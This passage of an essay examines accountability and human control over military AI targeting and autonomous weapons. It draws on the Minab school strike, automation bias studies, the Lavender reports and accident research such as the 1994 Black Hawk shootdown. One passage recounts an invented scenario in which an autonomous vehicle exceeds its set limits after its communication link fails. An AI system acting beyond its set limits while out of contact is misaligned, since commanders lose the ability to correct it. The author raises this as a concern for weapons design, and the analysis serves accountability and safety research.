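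The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays earlier reports that Maven included Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, and that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That doesn't establish that Claude suggested the school or handled its file. It is also unknown how the software ranked the site, what the staff saw on their screens, and who gave the final approval. A published report could answer most of these questions.

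### Where the American investigation stands

In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a general from outside Centcom would investigate the deadly strike on an Iranian school. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Preliminary findings had already pointed to an American targeting mistake based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

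The general submitted his investigation in April, and it went for review to Centcom, the command that had carried out the strike. In a July letter, Senator Tim Kaine asked Hegseth who else had to sign off on the report and by what criteria (Kaine, 2026). President Trump said in June, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty." In July he told an interviewer that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

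In October, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that Hegseth's advisers had told Pentagon staff they would hold back the report on the strike until after the November elections at the earliest. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Both houses of Congress had draft defence bills that would force disclosure. On 22 November, almost three weeks after the elections, the Russian news site 72news, drawing on The Atlantic, still reported that no cause had been given. The public record does not show that anyone has been punished or compensated.

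The harshest official judgement so far has come from a fact-finding mission of independent experts set up by the UN Human Rights Council. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission said that the United States had attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reported. It called for full compensation. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which isn't binding, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

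The mission also differs from Bloomberg in saying that the Americans acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, somebody chose to trust a specific report without checking it properly, which is easier to call reckless than inheriting a wrong label from a database.

A criminal court would also ask who was aware of the risk. According to Bloomberg, the analyst had doubts about the building but took no part in the attack, and the commanders who ordered it never received his remark. The United States as a whole may have known enough to call off the attack, but a prosecutor needs one person who knew of the risk and went ahead anyway. Even if a prosecutor found such a person, a trial seems unlikely. Neither country belongs to the International Criminal Court, and the United States could veto any attempt by the Security Council to refer the case there.

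### Where the penalties fell

| Strike | Who received a penalty | Heaviest penalty | Criminal trial | Equipment or software that played a part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, 2015 | 16 service members, up to a general | Removal from command | No | Failed data link, inaccurate aiming |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | Ten defendants in a military court | 13 years in prison | Yes | Air-defence unit misaligned by 107 degrees |
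| Kabul, 2021 | Nobody | None | No | None that the inquiry stressed |
| Gaza convoy, 2024 | Five officers, up to the head of Southern Command | Dismissal | None by August 2024 | Camera that couldn't show logos at night |
| Minab, 2026 | Nobody, on the public record | None known | No | Unconnected databases, Maven |

The penalties went mainly to the people who fired, approved the attack or commanded the unit. In Kunduz and Gaza, these included fairly senior officers. But the heaviest penalties went to those most directly involved in using the weapon, and none of the people who kept the database, set the pace of the campaign or left the airspace open is known to have been penalized. Administrative measures replaced prosecution in Kunduz and, at least at first, in Gaza.

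Equipment or software played some part in four of the five strikes, yet no supplier is publicly known to have been held to account. Investigators could reasonably have asked why an air-defence unit can be ready to fire when it is misaligned by 107 degrees. Palantir has changed Maven since Minab. According to an unnamed source cited by Bloomberg, the system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and has already caught some. The change is welcome, and it suggests that a check many staff thought they already had was technically possible all along.

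These five famous cases probably overstate how often anyone investigates mistaken strikes, because foreign governments, large charities or a very high death toll kept them in the news. In May the head of Centcom told senators that the 13,629 munitions used in the war with Iran had led to only one active civilian casualty investigation, which was into Minab, as The Intercept (2026) reported.

### The case for not prosecuting honest mistakes

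Armed forces have serious reasons to prefer reprimands to trials. The gunship's crew had just escaped a missile and believed they were helping soldiers in a fight. The Tor operator thought he had seconds to stop an attack on Tehran. If people in such positions risked prison whenever they were wrong, some would hesitate while their comrades died, and others would hide mistakes that the next crew needs to hear about. These are good reasons for the law to keep excusing honest mistakes, even when the result is terrible.

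That argument is convincing for people who are under fire and did what they reasonably could. It is much less convincing for the Minab planners, who were not under fire when they drew up the list. The school was a fixed site, and its play markings had been visible from space for years. The staff who had to finish the list were under real time pressure, but their own leaders had created it.

The argument also applies only to crimes, yet after the Kabul strike the finding of an honest mistake meant that no one was disciplined either. The generals who recommended against discipline led commands that were involved in the operation or had an interest in it, so even a correct finding was hard for outsiders to trust.

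The Kabul strike seems the closest precedent for the farmer's case. Investigators in Kunduz, Tehran and Gaza could identify someone who had breached a procedure, for example by firing without approval. The people who launched the five drones followed their procedures, including the instruction to install the update. If autonomous weapons move more of the decision into software that everyone uses as approved, investigators will probably find fewer breaches. If anyone investigates, the farmer can expect an apology and perhaps a replacement truck.

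## Can an operator or commander keep control of such a system?

The operator could have stopped the five drones at 5:40, so in one sense he controlled them, but he saw only a match. Campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" to exclude cases like this, in which a person has a button but can't make a useful decision with it. Diplomats have since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2026, two civil society organisations held a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", according to UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office.

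### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to work out what such control requires. They started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people control an action when the decision process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic may know that he should go out and help an injured stranger but find it almost impossible, so his decision process doesn't respond properly to the reason. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because she chose to rely on the coin.

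Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people decide, and they set two conditions for control:

1. Tracking: people and machines together must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances".
2. Tracing: at least one person who helped design or use the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for it.

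Tracking depends on what the drones would do if the facts were different. They should strike a military truck and hold fire on a civilian one in a wide range of conditions. A good test score isn't enough to show that they would. An algorithm meant to recognize wolves scored well even though it was detecting snow, and it failed when shown a husky in the snow.

The firm's warning is better evidence than one burnt truck that the drones fail the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that software makes errors and that people have to set a reasonable threshold, so a single error doesn't prove failure. If the software can tell a water tank from a military truck at noon but not in dust at dawn, the same five drones may satisfy the condition at noon and fail it at 5:40. Control then depends partly on where and when someone uses the weapon. The planner could improve it by waiting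 for better light or choosing a stretch of road that farmers don't use, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists.

Tracing requires one person who has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility.

| Person | Understands how the new software behaves in dust at dawn? | Expects to answer for the strike? |
|---|---|---|
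| The firm's engineer | Partly | No, the military decides how to use it |
| Ministry tester | No, the update came later | Only for the test |
| Planner | Only the system's stated limits | For the area, time and target type |
| Commander | Not if the warning never reached him | Yes |
| Operator | No | Perhaps, since he launched the drones |

Nobody clearly both understands the machine's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost exactly this situation, in which programmers know the limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. They conclude that such a weapon is outside meaningful human control even if nobody means to misuse it. Better training for the commander would help, but the night-before update could make that training outdated by morning, because he would have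 learned how the old version behaved.

The words "in a position to understand" are a weak point in the theory. If the warning about dust was in a ministry file that the commander could have requested, perhaps he was in a position to understand it, but then almost any army that keeps records would meet the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly answer this by saying that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make that check unduly difficult. A warning that takes a week to find therefore shouldn't be enough to meet the condition.

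Their conditions for meaningful human control also don't guarantee good behaviour. Suppose a commander knows that the drones can't tell farm trucks from military ones, and sends them anyway because he wants the road empty. On this theory he has meaningful human control over the drones, even though he is very probably a war criminal.

### Control before launch

The philosopher Peter Asaro and others think a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thinks commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch, even if nobody takes part at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with him that people can control an attack from far away and well in advance. But they doubt that today's procedures are enough, because commanders would need to understand much more about the software.

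*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) gives the example of an expert archer who senses the changing wind and shoots during a lull. She can't steer the arrow after releasing it, but few people would say she lacked control over the shot. The comparison suits a missile fired at a particular bunker better than it suits the five drones, since an arrow doesn't choose among targets. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes control by design from a person's power to stop an engagement, and treats that power as a last resort for emergencies.

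The planner can limit the area, the time, the target type and the number of engagements. A rough calculation shows what the first three do. Suppose civilian trucks appear at a rate of $\lambda$ per square kilometre per hour, the drones search an area $A$ for $T$ hours, and they mistake each civilian truck for a military one with probability $p$. The expected number of mistaken strikes is

$$E = \lambda A T p$$

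The planner's area is eight square kilometres and his window is one hour. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the drones meet four civilian trucks on average. If $p$ is 0.05, $E$ is then 0.2, or an average of one mistaken strike in every five missions. Halving both the area and the window reduces this to one in twenty. If he waited until nine o'clock, the light would be better but more farmers would be on the road. If $p$ fell to 0.01 while traffic tripled, $E$ would be 0.12, which is still lower than the 0.2 at dawn. A narrower target type, such as trucks towing guns, would probably lower $p$ too.

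These figures are invented, and in practice the planner may have the wrong value of $p$. If the update made the software mistake every water tank for a military marking, $p$ would be close to one for trucks like the farmer's. A limit on the number of engagements would still help, because drones that may attack only once can destroy at most one truck by mistake, however bad the software is.

This limit of one attack only works if the drones can tell one another when one of them has attacked. If jamming blocks those messages, each of the five drones could attack once. The planner could avoid this by letting only one drone attack and using the others as lookouts, but then he can't destroy a column of twelve trucks.

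Limits set beforehand also can't account for what nobody expected, such as a wedding party on the road. A person watching the attack might notice the party if she has enough time.

### Six seconds for each decision

Suppose one operator supervises 100 drones and each asks for one decision every ten minutes. The operator has $600/100 = 6$ seconds per decision. Even this assumes that the requests arrive at perfectly regular intervals. If they arrive at random and he needs five seconds for each, he is busy for a share $\rho = 5/6$ of the time, and a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before he looks at a request:

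$$W = \frac{5\rho}{2(1-\rho)} = 12.5 \text{ seconds}$$

If the operator needs six seconds or more per decision, the queue of requests keeps growing. Real requests would probably bunch together more than random ones, because drones that fly together tend to find the same column at the same time. If each decision should get a full minute, one operator can handle ten drones at most, and 100 drones need ten operators who watch constantly.

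Designers can avoid this by having the drones send their operators fewer questions. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this in a programme called OFFSET, with field exercises at US Army urban training sites. The last exercise involved more than 100 ground and air vehicles. Swarm commanders chose a "play", like an American football quarterback, and made small adjustments while the vehicles did their own driving and flying (engineers.scot, *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person*, 2024). *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) used the exercises to study the commanders' workload. Every ten minutes, the commanders reported their workload and how stressed or tired they were.

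In one particularly hard multi-day experiment, the commanders were overloaded only 3% of the time, according to IEEE Spectrum. Adams said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the commanders' estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that they still completed their missions.

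The OFFSET exercises ended in 2021, and vehicles that need less help may since have made the job easier. But the 3% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because people are most likely to be overloaded when a lot is happening, which in combat may well be when the drones find targets. At one request every six seconds, three minutes of overload would cover 30 decisions. The commanders also had human help. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, a 2023 paper on one OFFSET team, lists five human roles, including a swarm operator and an engineer who looked after the swarm's health. That team's swarm commander set the objectives and the plan but didn't directly command the swarm. OFFSET is good evidence that one person can direct 100 robots with some support, but much weaker evidence that the same person could check whether each robot had found a lawful target.

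Newer research looks at what happens when the number of drones changes, as it would if an enemy shot some down. For *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload.

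Adding or removing two drones between clips hardly affected accuracy. People did worse after eight were added and better after eight were removed. After small decreases, they often rated their workload at least as high as if the number had stayed the same, perhaps because the earlier effort hadn't worn off. These results are tentative because there were so few participants, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most such monitoring. Still, an operator who has just lost eight drones to jamming and then gets them all back may need more than six seconds to make the next decision.

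### Do people question the software?

Even operators who have enough time may accept whatever the software suggests. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to rely on it too little. Armed forces have known about the danger of automation bias since at least 2003, when Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft, partly because their units relied on automated settings by default.

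*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this on 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's and practised five times with feedback. In ten further rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft that was partly or completely obscured. In most rounds, they then saw advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

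In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answer 23% of the time after seeing advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge may make people more willing to defer to a machine, but the study didn't assign background at random, so other differences between the groups could explain the result. If the pattern is real, a half-day introduction to AI could make operators worse at their job. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points on average.

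Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was right. The average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing between friend and enemy, and people who perform that badly are often sensible to take advice. Among those who did poorly in practice, participants with the most AI background used the AI's advice best, with an accuracy of nearly 70%, compared with about 50% for those with the least.

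The participants also committed to an answer before they saw any advice. The operator of the five drones sees the software's match first, which gives him less chance to form his own view, so he might defer more often than the participants did. But he has training and much more at stake than members of the public filling in a survey.

Published experiments from 2025 or 2026 that tested soldiers on targeting decisions with AI advice are hard to find. The closest evidence is a 2024 study by Lushenko and Sparrow. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) summarises its finding that American military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where people directed the machines than in one where a machine gave the directions. These preferences are little evidence of whether the cadets would notice a wrong label on a farmer's truck.

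### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known account of such checks in a real war concerns Lavender, the Israeli system in Marta Bo's example of a forced error. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. The officers said the army approved the system after a check of several hundred names found it about 90% accurate.

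At 20 seconds for each target, one officer working eight hours a day could approve all 37,000 names in 26 days. But the speed of the check is a smaller problem than its content, which was mainly whether the target was male. Checking for a male voice or face catches an error only when Lavender has marked a woman. If Lavender has marked a man who only shares a militant's name, he passes the check however long the officer spends on it.

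The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition. Some officers could have ignored such rules, so this part of the denial is compatible with the 20-second check. The two accounts of what the software does are much harder to reconcile. Outsiders would need the approval records to find out how long the checks took and what the officers looked at.

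### Command instead of control

If operators have too little time and tend to agree with the software, it might be better not to rely on them. Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". Their model is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. They would treat machines as subordinates.

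Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", in which a commander sets out before a mission what a weapon may do in various situations. These directives resemble the instructions that patients write in case they later can't speak for themselves.

Hepworth and colleagues give practical reasons not to rely on an operator to intervene. The operator needs a communication link, which an enemy can jam, and waiting for a person gives up much of the speed that made the machine attractive. They add that armed forces already assign responsibility through command. They would therefore rely on certified limits for the machine, training, clear orders and reporting rules, and hold the commander responsible for the whole mission.

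They illustrate the idea with an invented story about an unarmed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes, and he chooses a partly covered one. He tells it to put concealment ahead of speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5% to the journey. When dust could reveal its position, the vehicle slows down, which adds 2 to 3%, within its limit. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle asks for approval, but the message doesn't get through, so it starts the detour anyway. The commander approves it when the link returns.

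That is a sensible way to save a wounded soldier, but a worrying example for weapons. The vehicle went past its limit because the link failed, and a weapon's limits matter most when the link is down because nobody can correct the weapon. Suppose the five drones lost contact just as the supply column left their four-by-two-kilometre area. If they inferred that the commander wanted the column destroyed, they might follow it into a village. A weapon under this kind of command would need some limits that it may never relax, however well it interprets the mission.

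Another objection is that drones make poor subordinates. Unlike a soldier, a drone given vague orders can't recognise that something is wrong, refuse, or be punished for a crime. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines, but argue that a commander's confidence in a tested machine is enough. Legally, though, command responsibility requires a human subordinate who committed a crime. And a commander who can't predict how the machine will interpret his purpose may have to answer for decisions he wouldn't have made.

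Hepworth and colleagues also want to ensure accountability at the level of the whole military unit. That could bring back the problem of many hands, unless the unit has clearly assigned each duty to somebody. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots takes the opposite view of accountability. In March, a month before the Australian proposal appeared, its statement to diplomats, *Box V* (2026), argued that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

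Part of this disagreement comes from different definitions. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would count a commander as having control without such oversight if the machine reliably responded to the right reasons and the commander understood it well enough to answer for it. A careful version of meaningful human command could meet both of these conditions. But if it merely set the machine a broad purpose and issued the commander a certificate, it would fail the second condition, tracing, for the same reason as the five drones.

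### The nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to people who have formal control but little real influence. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

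One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who were used to letting it fly at that altitude, suddenly had to take over with unreliable instruments, and they stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but explanations that stop at pilot error leave out that the designers had given them the job at the moment when it was hardest.

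*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) applies the idea to people who have too little time or information for the decision they must make. The operator of the five drones could easily be one of them. If the ministry had required him to press "confirm", an inquiry would have found his name beside the strike and could have blamed him more easily, but he would have known no more about the truck, and the farmer would have been no safer.

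The nearest person doesn't always take all the blame. After the strikes in Kunduz and Gaza, armed forces also penalised senior officers. Some operators do deserve blame, such as one who sees the water tank clearly and lets the attack continue. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone is most useful as a warning about new safeguards. Making a commander answerable under meaningful human command could mean that the commander, instead of the operator, is blamed for failures they had little control over.

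The ministry can test whether its operators would catch the system's mistakes. It could insert known civilian vehicles into exercises run at a realistic pace, label them as military, and count how often operators stop the attack. The human check is worth a great deal if operators catch nine in ten, but if they catch almost none, the ministry should approve the weapon only for missions in which it would be acceptable without human supervision.

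## What do accident research and safety engineering explain?

An operator's check is usually one of several safeguards, and accident researchers have long studied how a series of safeguards can fail at once. In one of their standard cases, two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather on 14 April 1994, killing all 26 people on board. *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems* (2008), an Australian defence report, lists the shootdown alongside the Bhopal gas leak and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger.

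### Two helicopters in the no-fly zone

Operation Provide Comfort was a coalition effort to protect the Kurds by keeping Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by US congressional investigators, reconstructs the following events. Two Army Black Hawks were carrying coalition officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser deep into the no-fly zone. An AWACS, a radar plane whose crew directs other aircraft, was flying over Turkey, and its crew knew about the helicopters. Two Air Force F-15s then arrived to search the zone for hostile aircraft. Stars and Stripes (1994) reported that the F-15 pilots' morning briefing had covered Iraqi missile sites and the political situation in Rwanda, but nobody had mentioned the Black Hawks.

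The lead pilot found slow-moving aircraft on his radar and reported them twice to the AWACS. No controller warned him either time that they might be friendly. He made a pass lasting three or four seconds and took them for Hinds, Russian-made helicopters that Iraq used. His wingman looked for two or three seconds and radioed "Tally two". The lead pilot took this as agreement, but the wingman later said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot then destroyed one helicopter with a single missile.

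Any of the following safeguards might have prevented the attack. GAO and *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, explain why none of them did.

| Safeguard | Why it didn't stop the attack |
|---|---|
| Daily flight orders | They listed the helicopters' flights "as required", without times |
| Electronic identification | The helicopters sent the code for outside the zone. The fighters should still have received a reply, and nobody has established why they didn't |
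| Radio | The helicopters were on another frequency and lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios |
| AWACS controllers | The one who was tracking the helicopters thought they were near the edge of the zone |
| Airborne command officer on the AWACS | He could have stopped the fighters, but didn't expect them to fire so soon |
| Visual check | The pilots were too fast, high and far away to see the markings |

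An official who knew the investigations counted more than 130 separate mistakes.

### Drift away from the written rules

Scott Snook, an Army officer and organisational researcher who had himself been a victim of friendly fire, explained the shootdown by "practical drift". He defines it as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Drift happens in stages:

1. Planners write rules for a whole operation, assuming that its parts will depend closely on one another.
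2. On most days they don't, so each group adapts the rules to its own work.
3. The adaptations save effort and nothing goes wrong, so newcomers learn them as the normal way to do the job.
4. One day the groups suddenly do depend on one another, and each assumes that the others still follow the written rules.

The AWACS crews' treatment of helicopters fits this well. One controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and another handled aircraft inside it. Army helicopters usually stayed near the border, so handing them over and back probably seemed a waste of effort, and the first controller kept them. On 14 April the Black Hawks flew much further into the zone. They gave their destination by its code name, Lima, but the controller didn't know it meant the city of Irbil and didn't look it up. When investigators asked the crew's senior director who was responsible for tracking the helicopters,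 he replied, "No one is responsible," according to the encyclopaedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*.

Drift explains the pilots' haste less well. The rules required them to report any unidentified aircraft to the airborne command officer, and this requirement hadn't slowly faded from use. About a week earlier, after F-15 pilots at first ignored an order from that officer's colleague to break off an intercept, the director of operations had reminded their representative that the officer's word was final. Officials told GAO that the pilots were competing with F-16 pilots, two of whom were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later, though these officials had their own reasons to blame the pilots. The F-15s had time to return to Turkish airspace, refuel and come back before the helicopters could leave the zone.

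### A failure of control without a broken part

The engineer Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants accident models to go beyond assigning blame, so that engineers can find all the causes they might change. In her model, an accident happens when an organisation fails to enforce a safety constraint, such as "do not fire at friendly aircraft". Each level of the organisation controls the one below it through orders and procedures, and needs feedback to find out whether they are working. Controllers, whether people or computers, act on a picture of the situation. If that picture is wrong, they can cause a disaster even if every part works.

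Leveson and colleagues found that all the equipment in the 1994 case had worked as intended, except perhaps the identification system. The Army and the Air Force had developed their radios separately, so the radios were largely incompatible. The fighter pilots had trained with Army photographs of helicopters taken from the ground, and none showed a Black Hawk with the extra fuel tanks that made it resemble a Hind. The AWACS crew had never flown together before and had received one simulator session instead of two. That session's list of friendly aircraft omitted Black Hawks. Of the two experts on board to guide the crew, one was taking a break in the galley and the other had gone to read and nap. Eflein opens her account in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* with a line the Air Force Secretary wrote about UN peacekeeping missions a year before the accident, "Pre-mission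 briefings are sufficient".

The most useful finding is that one officer's good work hid a gap from the general in charge of the whole task force, who was best placed to close it. The general flew with the F-16s, whose squadron leader had gone out of his way to get the helicopters' schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low. The general saw the schedules at their briefings and assumed that every squadron had them, but the leader of the F-15 squadron had no similar reason to ask for them. An investigator looking for someone to blame would have had little reason to notice this.

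Snook and Leveson disagree about some of the causes. Snook thinks one controller didn't tell the other about the helicopters partly because a failed computer terminal kept them from sitting together. Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers didn't normally hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side. That seems right, though controllers sitting together might still have mentioned the flight in passing.

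Looking for causes in the organisation can also lead investigators to pass over what individuals did. The Air Force accident board's report omitted the pilots' duty to report to the command officer, partly because the officer already knew of the intercept and partly because the board thought command had broken down so widely that such calls may not have been common practice. GAO concluded that including this duty might have changed the later disciplinary decisions.

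The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins offers another way to study such cases. *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) describes how navigation teams on US Navy ships work out the ship's position. Some sailors take bearings on landmarks, another records them, and another draws the lines on a chart. None of them finds the position alone, so Hutchins studies the team and its instruments together and calls what they do distributed cognition.

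This approach traces how information changes form and where it gets lost. On the AWACS, an H on the radar screens marked the helicopters. When they flew behind mountains, their signals faded and the H eventually disappeared. A surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about it, but the director didn't respond and the arrow vanished after 60 seconds. In the five-drone example, the firm's warning about dust was a sentence in a document, but the operator saw only a match. Distributed cognition describes such losses well, but it doesn't settle who had the duty to prevent them.

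### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

The fighter pilots in 1994 had full control of their weapons. Patriot air-defence crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq relied on far more automation, and their units also killed people on their own side. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) attribute 6 of 33 British deaths and 19 of 139 American deaths in the main phase of that war to friendly fire of all kinds.

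Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, said the batteries had classified one as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response.

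The task force found, among other shortfalls, that the Patriot's operating procedures, displays and software were a poor match for that war. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army trained crews to trust the software. That makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when people may have no time to decide. But the Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

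Even a rare error can account for a large share of attacks when real targets are also rare. The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But they fired at only nine missiles, so two of their eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The five drones would face the same problem on a busy road with 100 civilian trucks for every military one. If all five had to agree before attacking, then on the earlier figures with a shared cause of error, they would attack 100 civilian trucks for every 59 military trucks they recognised, so most of their strikes would hit civilian trucks.

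The task force also found that the electronic identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. It was puzzled that nobody had the will to fix a known fault. The Pentagon had instead spent $3 billion since 1991 on improving the Patriot against ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

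The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. But operators need other information to check the software against, and the task force found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with poor links to other radars. The Black Hawk case is also a reason not to expect too much from human control, since two trained pilots looked at the helicopters and still misidentified them. CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017) treats the Patriot as a source of lessons for the American military as it adds autonomy to its forces.

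### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. They are also tightly coupled, which means that one event leads to the next too quickly or too rigidly for anyone to step in. Sooner or later, small failures will combine in a way that nobody foresaw. Perrow calls the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

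According to normal accident theory, extra safeguards can make a system less safe because they add parts and encourage people to rely on others to catch problems. Organisations also face a dilemma, because people on the spot need freedom to deal with surprises in a complex system, but tight coupling calls for strict central rules.

The five drones seem to meet both conditions. They share their readings and their software, and they may strike within seconds of a match. The 1994 case was complex enough, but the pilots partly created the tight coupling themselves. The helicopters posed no threat, so the pilots could have waited, made a second pass or asked for instructions. Designers can loosen the coupling in a drone group, for example by making the drones circle once more before they attack, though this risks losing the target.

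Researchers who study high-reliability organisations dispute Perrow's pessimism. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley began to study aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which had fewer serious accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to imply. They found that staff trained constantly, several people watched the same hazard, and authority moved to whoever knew most when things got busy. These organisations also encouraged people to report errors. In one well-known story, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson admitted losing a tool on the flight deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent the ship's aircraft to land bases until somebody found the tool, and the sailor received a commendation the next day.

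The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) with a history of near-accidents involving American nuclear weapons. He found that organisations with excellent safety records had often hidden dangerous mistakes or misread them as successes. His evidence is a good reason to distrust a clean record. Operation Provide Comfort also had a clean record, with over 50,000 flight hours in more than 1,000 days without a major accident.

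Warnings also preceded the shootdown. F-15 pilots had had near-collisions and refuelled unsafely, and officials had called a safety meeting about flight discipline weeks before it. Helicopter pilots testified that in October 1993 they had complained that fighters locked radar onto them too often, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters. They got new radios only after the shootdown, which killed 26 people.

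Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, since an accident supports it and a decade without one can be attributed to luck. Research on high reliability gives a military more practical guidance, but it draws on aircraft carriers, where crews who know one another launch and recover aircraft every day. The labellers, testers and planners behind the five drones may never meet.

### A hazard analysis of the five drones

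Leveson turned her accident model into System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method that people can use before anyone gets hurt.

The analysts first agree on which losses they want to prevent. For the five drones, these could be dead or injured civilians, destroyed civilian property, harm to the unit's own soldiers, and enemy supplies getting through. The last of these, a failed mission, belongs on the list because otherwise the safest choice would be never to launch the drones. The analysts then name the hazardous conditions that could lead to these losses, such as drones attacking an object that nobody has reliably identified.

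**Control structure.** Next they draw a diagram of who controls whom and what information comes back. The ministry gives the firm a contract and receives test reports. It gives the unit standing instructions and perhaps receives incident reports. The firm sends software to the unit. The planner sets limits, the commander orders the launch, and the operator can stop the drones. The drones send the operator the word "match".

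This drawing already shows some gaps. The unit has no direct way to tell the firm how an update performs in local dust, and the firm doesn't know when the next mission is. A farmer who loses his truck has no way to tell either the unit or the firm.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each command in the drawing and ask how it could lead to a loss. STPA considers four possibilities:

| Control action | Missing | Given in the wrong conditions | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon or lasting too long |
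|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit installs the update | A fault that the firm has fixed stays in the drones | The new version does worse in local dust | It arrives too late for a trial flight | Only three drones receive it, so the group runs two versions |
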